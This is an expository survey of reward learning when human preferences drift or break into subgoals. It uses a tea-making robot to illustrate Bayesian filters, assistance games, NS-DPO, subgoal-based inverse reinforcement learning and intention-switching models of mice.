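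The study also provides little evidence about learning from experience. Participants never found out what happened to a patient, so they could not compare outcomes with their expectations, as Cyert and DeGroot's consumer does after her first cup. Anything they learned came from thinking about the question. They were also members of the public deciding about invented patients, and doctors might waver less, or over different cases. Finally, the study took place within two weeks, and those who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days on average. That is long enough to detect the effects of moods, fatigue and second thoughts, but not the changes that come with illness, having children or aging.

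## Rewards that change while the human knows the current one

The simplest way to let a reward change is to index it by time. The single $\theta$ becomes a sequence $\theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_3, \dots$, and the human sees each new value before she acts. This drops the assumption that the reward is fixed but keeps the assumption that the human knows it, so her actions today are still good evidence about what she wants today. The robot can rely less on her actions from last month, because her preferences may have changed since then.

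### Tracking a taste that can flip

In the kitchen example, where the woman picks her favourite drink 90% of the time, suppose the robot now allows a 5% chance each night, rather than 1%, that her favourite has switched. Before she pours, the robot moves its belief $b$ that she prefers tea a little towards one half:

$$\bar b_t = 0.95\,b_{t-1} + 0.05\,(1-b_{t-1})$$

Then it sees what she pours and applies Bayes' rule. If she pours coffee, the new belief is

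$$b_t = \frac{0.1\,\bar b_t}{0.1\,\bar b_t + 0.9\,(1-\bar b_t)}$$

and if she pours tea, the 0.1 and the 0.9 change places. After a long run of teas the two steps balance, and the belief stops rising. Then she starts pouring coffee:

| | Belief in tea before she pours | She pours | Belief in tea that evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a long run of teas | 0.944 | tea | 0.993 |
| Next morning | 0.944 | coffee | 0.652 |
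| Second morning | 0.637 | coffee | 0.163 |
| Third morning | 0.197 | coffee | 0.027 |

The overnight step keeps the morning odds on tea at about 17 to 1, so when her taste really changes, she usually gets only one unwanted cup. The order of the cups now matters too. After ten teas followed by ten coffees, this robot is nearly certain that she prefers coffee, but after the same twenty cups in alternation, it is unsure.

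If her taste never changes, forgetting makes the robot err more often. She still slips and picks coffee one morning in ten, and sometimes two slips fall close together. Two coffees in a row lower the robot's belief that she prefers tea to 0.16, and the sequence coffee, tea, coffee lowers it to 0.49, just low enough for the robot to make coffee. Together, these patterns lead the robot to serve a lifelong tea drinker coffee on about 2% of evenings, or seven times a year. After a few weeks of teas, the fixed-θ robot would hardly ever make that mistake.

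A robot designed to expect more frequent changes makes more mistakes when the human's preference is stable. Once the assumed chance of a switch is as high as the chance of a slip (10% here), a single coffee outweighs all her earlier choices. The robot then copies her latest drink, so it serves a lifelong tea drinker the wrong one about one evening in ten. Something similar happens in larger systems. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from pairwise preferences with a filter of this general kind, and reports that the network did not learn at all when the assumed drift was set much above a very small value.

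When the hidden quantity is a number rather than one of two tastes, the usual tool is the Kalman filter. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) sets it out for rewards that drift at random. The robot keeps an estimate $m$ and a variance $P$, which measures how unsure it is. After an observation $r_t$ it updates them by

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + K_t\,(r_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad P_t = (1-K_t)(P_{t-1}+v), \qquad K_t = \frac{P_{t-1}+v}{P_{t-1}+v+s}$$

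where $v$ is the variance of the drift per step and $s$ the variance of the noise. With no drift, the weight $K$ on each new observation keeps shrinking, to about 1% after a hundred of them. With $v = 0.01$ and $s = 1$ it levels off near 10% and stays there. If the robot sees nothing, its estimate stays put while the variance grows by $v$ at every step. The tea robot does the same when its owner goes away for a month. It was 99% sure of tea when she left, and on her return it gives tea a 52% chance.

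### An assistance game with a new θ every round

A filter tells the robot what to believe about her. It leaves open how well she and the robot could do together if she chose her actions partly to inform it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study that problem in an online version of the assistance game. Before play starts, nature (whatever determines her preferences) writes down the whole sequence $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$. Each round then goes as follows:

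1. The human sees $\theta_t$ and acts.
2. The robot sees her action but not $\theta_t$, and acts in response.
3. Both receive the reward $r(a^H, a^R; \theta_t)$, a number between 0 and 1. The robot sees this number but can't tell what another action would have earned.

The third step grants the robot a good deal, since people don't usually give an accurate score after every favour.

Suppose the human wants tea on 50% of days, coffee on 30% and cocoa on 20%. She can't speak to the robot, but she can leave out a red mug or a blue one. The robot then makes a drink and earns 1 if it is the one she wants and 0 otherwise. With two mugs, a fixed plan can lead to at most two different drinks, so their best plan is for red to mean tea and blue to mean coffee. She gets the wrong drink on cocoa days whichever mug she leaves out, so the plan earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 per round on average.

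Her preferences keep changing, but the plan can stay the same because she signals that day's preference each morning. The two of them have to learn a code for these signals. With a third mug, they could score 1 every day.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret, the reward lost compared with the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. The human's policy $\pi_H$ turns preferences into actions, and the robot's policy $\pi_R$ turns her actions into responses:

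$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_R;\theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_R^{(t)};\theta_t)$$

With α = 1, this is ordinary regret. If the pair with the mugs earns 740 over 1,000 days while they work out their code, their regret is 60. But the guarantees hold only for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, which means the long-run average reward will be at least 63% of the best possible. In this kitchen, that minimum is 0.506 per day, slightly more than the 0.5 a robot would earn by ignoring the mugs and always making tea.

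The factor of $1-1/e$, about 63%, comes from the difficulty of finding good codes. Some of the robot's actions may each satisfy several preferences, as a tray with both tea and biscuits might. With $k$ signals, the robot can use $k$ different actions, and it should choose them to satisfy the human on as many days as possible. This is known as the maximum coverage problem. A simple method takes the action that satisfies her most often, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. Each pick closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best total, so after $k$ picks the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of that total, which is always less than $1/e$. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing a fraction larger than $1-1/e$ is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this result to assistance games. Unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, which few computer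 scientists believe, no fast pair of learning algorithms can guarantee more than 63% with regret that grows appreciably more slowly than the number of rounds.

This is a worst case. In the kitchen with the mugs, each drink satisfies only one preference, so picking the two most common is exactly right and is easy.

### How fast they learn, and who does the work

The human does most of the planning in these algorithms. She feeds all the past values of θ into a procedure that chooses policies for both players, then follows her own. The robot doesn't know the plan, so it learns by trial and error which response scores well after each of her actions, and has to learn again when the plan changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed the procedure to change the plan only about $\sqrt{T}$ times over $T$ rounds. A learner that must follow $S$ changes in that time loses about $\sqrt{ST}$, so with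 $S = \sqrt{T}$ the total loss is about $T^{3/4}$.

The two can do better if they agree on a code book before the first round. When the plan changes, she plays a prearranged string of actions that means "new policy coming" and then spells the policy out. Each announcement takes a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so the total loss falls to about $\sqrt{T}$. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on that rate. At this rate, the players need four times as many rounds to halve the average loss per round, compared with sixteen times as many at the earlier rate. Nobody knows whether they could reach the better rate without the code book.

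These results are far from practical for a household. Over 1,000 days with two mugs, the opening string would be 20 mornings long and the policy would take four more, and during those 24 mornings the robot could learn nothing from the mugs about what she wanted to drink. The constants are also large. Applied as published to two mugs and three drinks, the $T^{3/4}$ bound exceeds the total available reward until play has lasted more than a hundred million rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary. They show that a changing θ doesn't rule out efficient learning in principle, provided that the human knows θ every time and can run a demanding algorithm.

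### Why nature has to move first

All of this assumes that nature fixes the preferences before play. An appendix to the same paper shows that if nature can instead choose each $\theta_t$ after seeing the earlier rounds, it can limit the players to an average of one half with three drinks and two mugs.

In each round, at least one drink gets through correctly no more than half the time. If tea and coffee both get through more than half the time, one mug must lead to tea more than half the time and the other to coffee, so neither mug can lead to cocoa more than half the time. Nature picks a drink that gets through no more than half the time, which limits the players to an average of 1/2 per round. Over the whole sequence, at least one drink comes up on no more than a third of days, so a fixed code for the other two would have earned an average of at least 2/3. The players therefore earn at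 least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 less per round than that code, however they learn and however long they play.

The published theorem concerns exact regret, with α = 1. With three drinks, the argument doesn't rule out the weaker 63% guarantee, because 63% of 2/3 is 0.42 and the players may already be earning more than that. With five drinks and four mugs, it narrowly rules the guarantee out, since 63% of 4/5 is 0.506. As the number of drinks grows, the unavoidable loss rises towards 0.13 per round.

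The code book fails if nature can react to the human's actions. She and the robot draw the opening string at random after nature has fixed the preferences, so the chance that her ordinary actions ever reproduce it is at most 1 in $T$. If nature could react, then once she had used the string, it could choose preferences that led her to play it again by accident. The robot would then mistake her next few mugs for a new policy.

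The theorem means that no guarantee can cover every way in which preferences might respond to past events, including the robot's own behaviour. Real preferences are not adversarial, though, and the theorem does not rule out guarantees for milder kinds of dependence, such as a person tiring of whatever she drank yesterday. Hindsight is also a doubtful standard in such cases, because the comparison takes the drinks she wanted as given, and she might have wanted different ones if she had followed a different code.

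### Giving recent feedback more weight

Developers who train language models on human feedback face drift in another form. They collect comparisons over months or years, then train once on the whole pile. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted a common training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model straight from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without fitting a separate reward model. Their version, NS-DPO, multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

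$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma\big(h(x_i, a_i, a_i')\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time when somebody preferred response $a_i$ to $a_i'$ for the prompt $x_i$, and $T$ is the present. The term $h$ measures how much more strongly the model favours $a_i$ over $a_i'$ than it did before training, and σ turns that into a probability. The factor γ discounts older comparisons, unlike the γ in a Markov decision process, which discounts future rewards. At γ = 1 the formula is ordinary DPO. At γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

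Weighting cups with a γ of 0.95 discounts old evidence much more slowly than the tea robot's filter does with a 5% chance of a switch, though the two settings may look alike. After a long run of teas, a robot that weighted cups this way would need 14 coffees to conclude that the human now prefers coffee, while the filter needs two. To match the filter, γ would have to be about 0.7.

Son and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one for present preferences. With $n$ comparisons, $d$ features and a total drift of at most $B_T$, the shortfall is of order $d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithms. Without drift, standard methods achieve $n^{-1/2}$. The proof uses $B_T$ to set γ, which requires knowing the total drift in advance. The bound shrinks with more data only if $B_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. If people's preferences drift at a steady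 rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound gets worse as data comes in.

The experiments used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and artificial drift over 100 time steps. In one experiment, the answers to survey questions about global issues moved gradually from typical American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, against about 55% for methods that ignore dates. Adding the date to the prompt hardly helped. In other experiments, the labels switched abruptly from one automated judge to another. When the switch came late and affected most of the labels, NS-DPO was ahead by as much as 20 percentage points. With no drift, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

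That last result seems to contradict the tea robot's seven unwanted coffees a year. The difference is probably the amount of data. With 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 steps, a γ of 0.95 still leaves the equivalent of about 2,000 fresh comparisons, while a robot that sees one cup a day is left with the equivalent of 20. So Son and colleagues' advice that discounting does no harm when nothing has changed may hold for a large dataset but not for data from one person. In one set of experiments, they also calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know. The drift in these datasets is between countries or between automated judges, and no individual changed her mind. The results therefore show that the method copes with changing labels, but provide little evidence about how people's preferences change.

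### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting a person's statements by age assumes that all her preferences expire at the same rate. A woman who switches from tea to coffee may still want her drink without sugar, but a robot that forgets uniformly will have to ask about the sugar again. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of AI memory built from real online activity, suggests that interests usually persist. Of 1,554 sustained interests, users kept returning to 77%, while 13% faded. Keeping every preference also causes errors. In cases designed to detect reliance on expired preferences, one memory system made that mistake 51.4% of the time.

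In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose a system that forgets in response to mistakes. It chooses which of several language models' responses to show a user, receives a score only for that response, and tracks the uncertainty along each direction in a space of features. In ordinary methods of this type, uncertainty only decreases. PEARL compares each error with the recent average error for that user. If the error is unusually large, PEARL restores uncertainty along the direction where it occurred and leaves the other directions unchanged.

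They tested PEARL on 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models, and added the drift themselves. At a moderate level of drift, PEARL scored 4 points higher than the simple method of always choosing the response with the best predicted score, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget uniformly. When preferences didn't change, it roughly matched the simple method. They also proved that no fixed rate of exploration does well both when preferences are stable and when they shift, which fits the trade-off in the kitchen.

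If the human is willing to correct the robot, a much simpler method can work. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) describes an assistant that keeps written notes on each user. It asks before acting when its notes don't settle what to do, and revises them when the user corrects it afterwards. Asking first doesn't help when preferences drift, because an assistant whose notes list "Coke" has no reason to ask whether the user still wants it. Liang and colleagues show that without corrections, mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If each correction reveals the right action, $K$ changes of preference lead to at most about $K$ mistakes. The proof assumes that the user notices each mistake, reports it and gives the right correction.

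### Actions that can't be undone

The stakes are higher when the robot can do something permanent, such as giving away the coffee machine to make room for a better teapot, than when it can only make an unwanted cup of coffee. If the robot assumes θ is fixed and is sure the human prefers tea, it has no reason to keep the machine. But if her preference has a 5% chance of switching each day, the robot should expect her to want coffee on nearly half of all days from next month onwards. A robot that allows for change would therefore probably be more careful about closing off options.

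*Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024), an MIT master's thesis supervised by Hadfield-Menell, tested this idea in very small games with two or four locations. The human's goal moved between locations, and the robot could permanently remove the routes connecting them. When the human acted optimally, the robot rarely removed routes. When the human acted at random or only approximately well, the robot removed routes more often as the goal moved more often, which is the opposite of what the argument about the coffee machine predicts.

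One possible explanation is that an open route is valuable only if the human will use it well. An expert will follow the goal wherever it moves, so the robot does best to leave every route open. A clumsy human may use the same route to wander away from the goal, and a goal that keeps moving gives her more chances to do so. These games are too small to confirm this explanation, but they show that a robot won't necessarily be cautious just because its model includes changing rewards, since its caution also depends on how competent it takes the human to be.

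### Treating her latest word as correct

Models that drop the fixed-reward assumption still treat the human as the authority on her present reward. The tea robot assumes that, apart from random slips, her choice today comes from her current taste. In the online game, she sees $\theta_t$ before she moves. Son and colleagues say they regard present preferences as the ones that matter most, and Liang and colleagues' assistant rewrites its notes when the human corrects it.

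The human's latest feedback may not deserve that much trust. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated a language model's answers when they received them and again after acting on them, and they often revised their first ratings, especially of accuracy and relevance. Their preferences need not have changed in between, because learning how the advice worked in practice could explain the revisions. A system that collects only immediate ratings and gives the newest ones the most weight will keep relying on the kind of rating that people often revise later.

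Keswani and colleagues ask whether, when someone's moral preferences change, an AI should follow the earlier ones, the later ones, an average or neither. They think the answer depends on the reason for the change, so an AI should count a judgement that has matured with reflection but not one that has slipped through tiredness. Giving more weight to recent answers favours the later judgement in both cases.

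These models also can't describe a woman who doesn't yet know what she likes. If she pours coffee two mornings in a row just to try it, the tea robot infers that her taste has probably changed.

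## Subgoals that change under a lasting reward

A woman who wants tea goes to the cupboard for a cup, then to the kettle, then to the shelf where she keeps the tea. Only her subgoal, the temporary target that serves a more lasting reward, has changed, but a robot built to track changing rewards might conclude that her tastes had changed twice. Several methods let a person's target vary from step to step in this way, but how they treat the lasting reward is a separate question.

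### Mistaking a means for an end

If the robot only sees her fetch a cup, it may infer that she values holding cups. A reward for tea would explain the walk to the cupboard equally well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can avoid the mistake in principle, but the robot must see what she does next and include a reward for tea among the explanations it considers.

Learning from comparisons makes the mistake more likely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in one case and look for a healthier ice cream in the other. Marklund and colleagues suppose that someone who compares two short sequences of events, $h$ and $h'$, also considers where each one leaves her:

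$$P(h \text{ over } h') = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t) + V(s_T) - \sum_t r(s'_t) - V(s'_{T'})\Big)$$

Here $V$ is the value of the final state, which counts the rewards she expects afterwards, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Standard reward learning fits the same formula without the two $V$ terms, so the learned reward includes the later rewards she expects. They prove that unlimited data gives a learned reward equal to $V$ plus a constant in the simplest case, where she compares single steps from the same starting point and the comparisons link all the states. The cup then looks good in itself because tea usually follows it.

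Marklund and colleagues also show how badly this can go, using a three-state example that can be adapted to the kitchen. Suppose the robot has to wait 100 minutes on average for a chance to make tea. It then spends a minute holding the cup, which is worth −1 to the woman because it is in her way, and a minute serving the tea, which is worth 20 to her. Repeating this gives her 19 every 102 minutes, or about 0.19 a minute. Now suppose the learned reward for holding the cup is +1 instead of −1. Under that reward, making tea yields 21 every 102 minutes, or about 0.21 a minute, while holding the cup yields 1 a minute. The robot therefore holds the cup forever, and the woman loses 1 a minute, the worst possible result. They prove that any fixed degree of mixing value into reward, however slight, leads to this result if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough. The theorem covers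 only their small example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the robot can rarely reach what the woman wants and can stay indefinitely at a step on the way.

People spend most of their time on steps of this kind. Rohin Shah's summary of *Human Compatible*, a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, describes people as "nearly always in some deeply nested plan". Shah uses himself as the example. He is writing the summary for a newsletter, which is part of other plans, and the link to his preferences is "very far up". He isn't considering whether to become a fireman as he writes.

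Both points are problems for Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose better actions. It compares the chosen action with every available action, so an afternoon Shah spends writing counts as evidence against a career in firefighting that he never considered. A thousand keystrokes may also follow from a single decision to write the newsletter, and a robot that treats them as separate choices will become far too confident in what it infers from them.

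### Dividing behaviour into subgoals

In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How (2012) divide a person's observed steps into groups instead of looking for one reward function that explains them all. Each group has its own simple reward, which is a positive constant at one place (the subgoal) and zero everywhere else. "Nonparametric" means that nobody has to fix the number of groups in advance.

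In their model, each step has two stages. The person first picks a subgoal using the Chinese restaurant process, named for the image of customers entering a restaurant who are more likely to join a table the more people already sit there. If she chose subgoal $j$ in $n_j$ of the earlier $i-1$ steps, she picks it again with probability $n_j/(i-1+\eta)$, and she picks a new subgoal with probability $\eta/(i-1+\eta)$. A higher value of η, called the concentration, makes new subgoals more likely. At η = 1, the expected number of subgoals is about five in a hundred steps and between seven and eight in a thousand.

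She then chooses an action by Boltzmann rationality, as if the subgoal were all she cared about, so the probability of each step comes from planning the best route there. To work backwards from her steps to her subgoals, the robot multiplies the two parts. Suppose it has seen nine steps and assigned six of them to the cup cupboard and three to the kettle. She takes a tenth step, roughly in the direction of the kettle. With η = 1, the calculation is:

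| Subgoal | Earlier steps | Prior | Probability of this step | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 6 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.23 |
| Kettle | 3 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.68 |
| A new one | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.09 |

Before this step, the cupboard was twice as likely as the kettle to be the person's goal, but someone heading for the cupboard would rarely move this way, so the kettle is now the best guess.

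There are too many ways of dividing the steps for the robot to check them all, so Michini and How use Gibbs sampling, which updates one unknown at a time and holds the rest fixed. The algorithm randomly draws an assignment for the tenth step, using the probabilities in the last column, and does the same for each of the other steps. It also redraws the location of each subgoal, given the steps now assigned to it. After many rounds, the share of rounds in which an answer appears approaches its probability given the evidence.

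To redraw a location, the algorithm has to calculate how well each candidate explains all the steps in the group together. Suppose the three steps have probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 if she was going to the kettle, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 if she was going to the sink. Multiplying them gives 0.216 and 0.05, so with equal priors the kettle gets 81%. Michini and How's printed formula adds the probabilities instead, which would give the kettle only 60%. Their own model implies multiplication, which Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) use for their later version in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*.

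Michini and How save a lot of computation by allowing only places the person visited as subgoals. The algorithm can then plan a route to each one once, at the start, while ordinary IRL has to plan again every time it updates its reward estimate. This assumes that she reaches every subgoal she sets herself.

### Grid worlds and a loop

Michini and How tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with simulated demonstrators who always made the best move. One demonstrator visited three places in turn, and the method found all three. After 100 rounds, it was still unclear which subgoal some steps belonged to, because a step can lead towards two places at once.

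Another demonstrator followed a single reward function, which suits ordinary IRL. The subgoal method matched the demonstrator's moves as well as three established methods did. It took about 15 seconds to prepare, compared with half a second for the others, but it needed 0.21 seconds a round, while the others needed 1.2 to 3.3 seconds. After sixteen rounds, it had used less total time than any of them.

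The most telling case was a loop, in which the demonstrator went round four places and finished where it had started. The established methods never converged on a reward that reproduced these moves, while the subgoal method found all four places. Assigning one reward to each place fails because someone who reached the most rewarding place on the circuit would do at least as well to stay there, and so would have no reason to keep going round. Many everyday activities also end where they began. A woman who takes a cup from the cupboard, drinks her tea, washes the cup and puts it back leaves the kitchen as she found it.

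These tests scored the method only on steps it had already seen, and Šošić and colleagues point out that it has no sensible way to predict new ones. In an unfamiliar spot, its probabilities for her subgoal depend only on how many earlier steps it assigned to each one. After the nine steps in the example, it would give a 60% chance that her subgoal is the cupboard anywhere in the kitchen, even if she already had a cup in her hand.

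### Adding constraints

A person carrying a full cup to a table also keeps it level. A robot that models her behaviour with subgoals alone can describe how she moves only by adding more places along her route. In *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) give each stretch of behaviour a subgoal and, where the evidence supports it, a set of constraints. The cup can therefore be required to stay level only while there is tea in it. Each constraint keeps some feature, such as the distance from a wall, within a margin of its average over that stretch. While a constraint is active, the model gives moves that break it zero probability and rescales the probabilities of the other moves.

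They trained a simulated robot arm on one demonstration of passing a clamp along a straight pipe, then tested it from 100 starting positions on that pipe and on three others. The same planner turned each method's result into movement. The numbers are successes out of 100, and ranges cover two settings, one that produced few subgoals and one that produced many.

| What the robot used | Straight pipe | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
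|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reward written by hand | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| A single reward learned by IRL | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Subgoals only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subgoals and constraints | 100 | 100 | 97–98 | 95–98 |

The robot never got around a bend when it used only subgoals, whether the method found 3 of them or 17. More places along the old route don't help on a new one, whereas the robot can stay aligned with any pipe. Park and colleagues chose the features in advance and included alignment with the pipe, so the robot had to learn when alignment mattered, but not that it could matter. Still, we can probably learn more about what someone cares about from a rule she follows in every kitchen than from a list of the places where she stood.

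### Keeping track of order

The Chinese restaurant process counts steps regardless of when they happened, a weakness it shares with the fixed-reward tea robot. Šošić and colleagues argue that the method therefore cannot distinguish a slip from a real change of intention.

In their version for changing intentions, each step forms a link either to another step or to itself, and linked steps share a subgoal. The probability of a link falls as the two steps get further apart in time. Take the nine steps from before, and suppose that the weight of a link halves with each step of distance, with the chance of a new subgoal kept at 0.1. The probabilities of her tenth step under each subgoal are the same as they were. Now the answer depends on what she was doing most recently:

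| | Cupboard | Kettle | A new subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order ignored | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Six cupboard steps, then three kettle steps | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Three kettle steps, then six cupboard steps | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

If she was already walking to the kettle, the robot infers from a step toward it that she is almost certainly still going there. If she was walking to the cupboard, the robot interprets the same step as a stumble, or perhaps the start of a new subgoal.

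Šošić and colleagues tested this on eight recordings of a person guiding a robot arm by hand through tasks such as tracing the outline of a flower. On average, their method's error in placing the subgoals was more than 70% smaller than that of Michini and How's method. The researchers measured error against their own division of the recordings, which they admit is somewhat subjective near the moments when the subgoal changes. Both methods also had each whole recording, so they could use the person's later actions to interpret her earlier ones, whereas a robot helping her make tea would have to guess her subgoal before she reached it.

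The same paper describes a problem with Boltzmann rationality, the usual model of human error, that applies to the cup. Suppose a cup is one step away along a corridor and the tea is ten steps away in the same direction. Both goals require a step forward, but discounting shrinks the more distant reward, and with it the difference in value between stepping forward and stepping back. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward that makes βR equal to 10 on arrival, someone going to the cup steps forward 85% of the time and someone going for the tea only 66%. Under this model, a single step forward is therefore evidence for the cup, although it fits both goals perfectly, and this accounts for part of the tendency to mistake means for ends.

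### Thirsty mice

Neuroscientists have taken up time-varying rewards to study animals, whose aims plainly shift during an experiment. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward as a blend of a few fixed maps of the environment:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k w_k(t)\, u_k(s)$$

Each map $u_k$ shows how attractive each place is for one purpose, such as finding water, and the weights $w_k(t)$ rise and fall smoothly over time. The suggested reasons for these changes are fatigue, satiation and curiosity.

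Later methods replaced the smooth blend with sudden switches, because there is evidence that mice alternate between distinct strategies. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), the chance of a switch depends only on the present intention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets it depend on the animal's location and lets the rewards depend on a short stretch of the animal's past. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network that summarises everything the animal has done so far and gives a probability for each intention at each step. The algorithm multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability of the observed action under that intention. This is Michini and How's assignment step with the network's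 output in place of the counts.

Sheng and colleagues applied it to ten thirsty mice that explored a maze in the dark for seven hours. With three intentions, called water, home and exploration, the model gave the mice's moves a typical probability of 52%, compared with 48% for the method of Ke and colleagues and 42% for a version of their own model with one reward. However, the network's input includes the current action, so it can favour whichever intention fits the move it is about to score, which may inflate the result.

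It may also help explain why adding intentions kept improving the fit. With six, the typical probability rose to 59%, and it was also still rising at six on recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The number of goals a creature is said to have is partly the analyst's choice. Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions for the mice, partly because the maze had two obvious attractions, and four for the robot arm, because with more the segments became too short to name.

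A more general difficulty is that if the reward may change at every step, any behaviour can be explained by giving each action its own reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by favouring explanations in which the reward switches as few times as possible. Some such assumption about the person is unavoidable, and it can't be inferred from the data.

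Other work groups whole recordings instead of looking for switches within one. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) first groups recordings in which people or machines move in similar ways, then learns a reward for each group. It counts a different strategy for the same task as a separate mode with its own reward. This is useful for sorting demonstrations from many people, but the method may treat two ways of making the same cup of tea as two different goals.

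### From subgoals to what she wants

All of these methods keep the known-reward assumption. They assume that the human knows her subgoal and pursues it with no more than random error. If the subgoal serves a lasting reward, they assume that she also knows that reward and how to pursue it.

The fixed-reward assumption is harder to locate in Michini and How's model, because its equations contain no lasting reward. The model draws each new subgoal independently, so nothing in it connects the cup to the kettle or either of them to tea. Taken literally, it describes a person whose reward changes every few steps for no reason. The idea that a stable preference lies behind the changes is an interpretation, though a very natural one.

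For some kinds of help this doesn't matter. A robot that infers she is going to the kettle can fill it for her without knowing why she wants hot water. But it can't work out from the list of subgoals what to do when she is out. If it treats each subgoal as a reward, it will end up standing there holding the cup, like the robot in the earlier example.

The obvious repair is to add a level. Suppose that her lasting reward parameter θ makes some subgoals likelier than others in a given situation. The robot could then treat subgoals as it used to treat actions:

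$$P(\theta \mid g_1,\dots,g_n) \propto P(\theta)\prod_i P(g_i \mid s_i;\theta)$$

Suppose the robot gives even odds that a person wants tea or coffee. Tea drinkers and coffee drinkers both fetch cups, so seeing her fetch one doesn't change the odds. If a tea drinker goes to the kettle with probability 0.4 and a coffee drinker with probability 0.3, seeing her go there makes the odds on tea 4 to 3. If she then reaches for the tea tin, which a tea drinker does with probability 0.5 and a coffee drinker with probability 0.02, the odds rise to about 33 to 1. Nearly all the information comes from the one subgoal that the two plans don't share, however many steps she spends on the others. But the same θ, with no time index, appears in every factor, as it did in the original IRL formula. Adding a level of subgoals therefore brings back the full fixed-reward assumption, now applied to the choice of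 subgoals rather than individual actions.

The probabilities also need a source. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) links subgoals to an end by learning which sequences of them lead to a given destination, but the destination has to be known during learning. Without a known destination, Sheng and colleagues' model divided the recordings of the remote-controlled robot arm into approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. Those labels would fit almost anything a person might do with an object, and they don't show why she wanted it moved.

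Alice's subgoals also depend on her beliefs. She eats vegetables because she thinks they are good for her. If she were wrong, eating them would still be her subgoal but would not increase her reward. To infer her reward from her subgoals, the robot has to know what she believes as well as what she does, but the models described here assume that she plans with correct beliefs about the world.

It is also unclear at which level of the nested plan to stop. Tea may itself be a means of staying awake, which may be a means of finishing some work. A kitchen robot can probably stop at tea, but a system that manages her whole week can't, because she may not want tea on Wednesday if she sleeps well on Tuesday.

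If a person goes to the coffee machine only to find out whether she likes coffee, a robot can identify her subgoal correctly and still wrongly conclude that she wants coffee.

### Subgoals she gives up

Suppose she takes down the tea tin, stops, puts it back and leaves the kitchen. She may have noticed that there is no milk, in which case she still wants tea but can't make it the way she planned. She may have remembered an appointment, and will want the tea when she comes home. Or she may have stopped liking tea. A subgoal model represents all three cases the same way, as a switch to a new subgoal somewhere outside the kitchen.

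Michini and How's version allows only places she reached as subgoals, so it can't represent the abandoned subgoal if she never got to it. If she had turned back halfway to the shelf, the algorithm would have had to place her subgoal where she turned. Šošić and colleagues' version can drop that restriction. In one of their examples, a traveller is distracted on the way somewhere and then resumes the journey. Allowing a destination outside the recorded path lets the model treat both parts of the journey as one trip to the same place.

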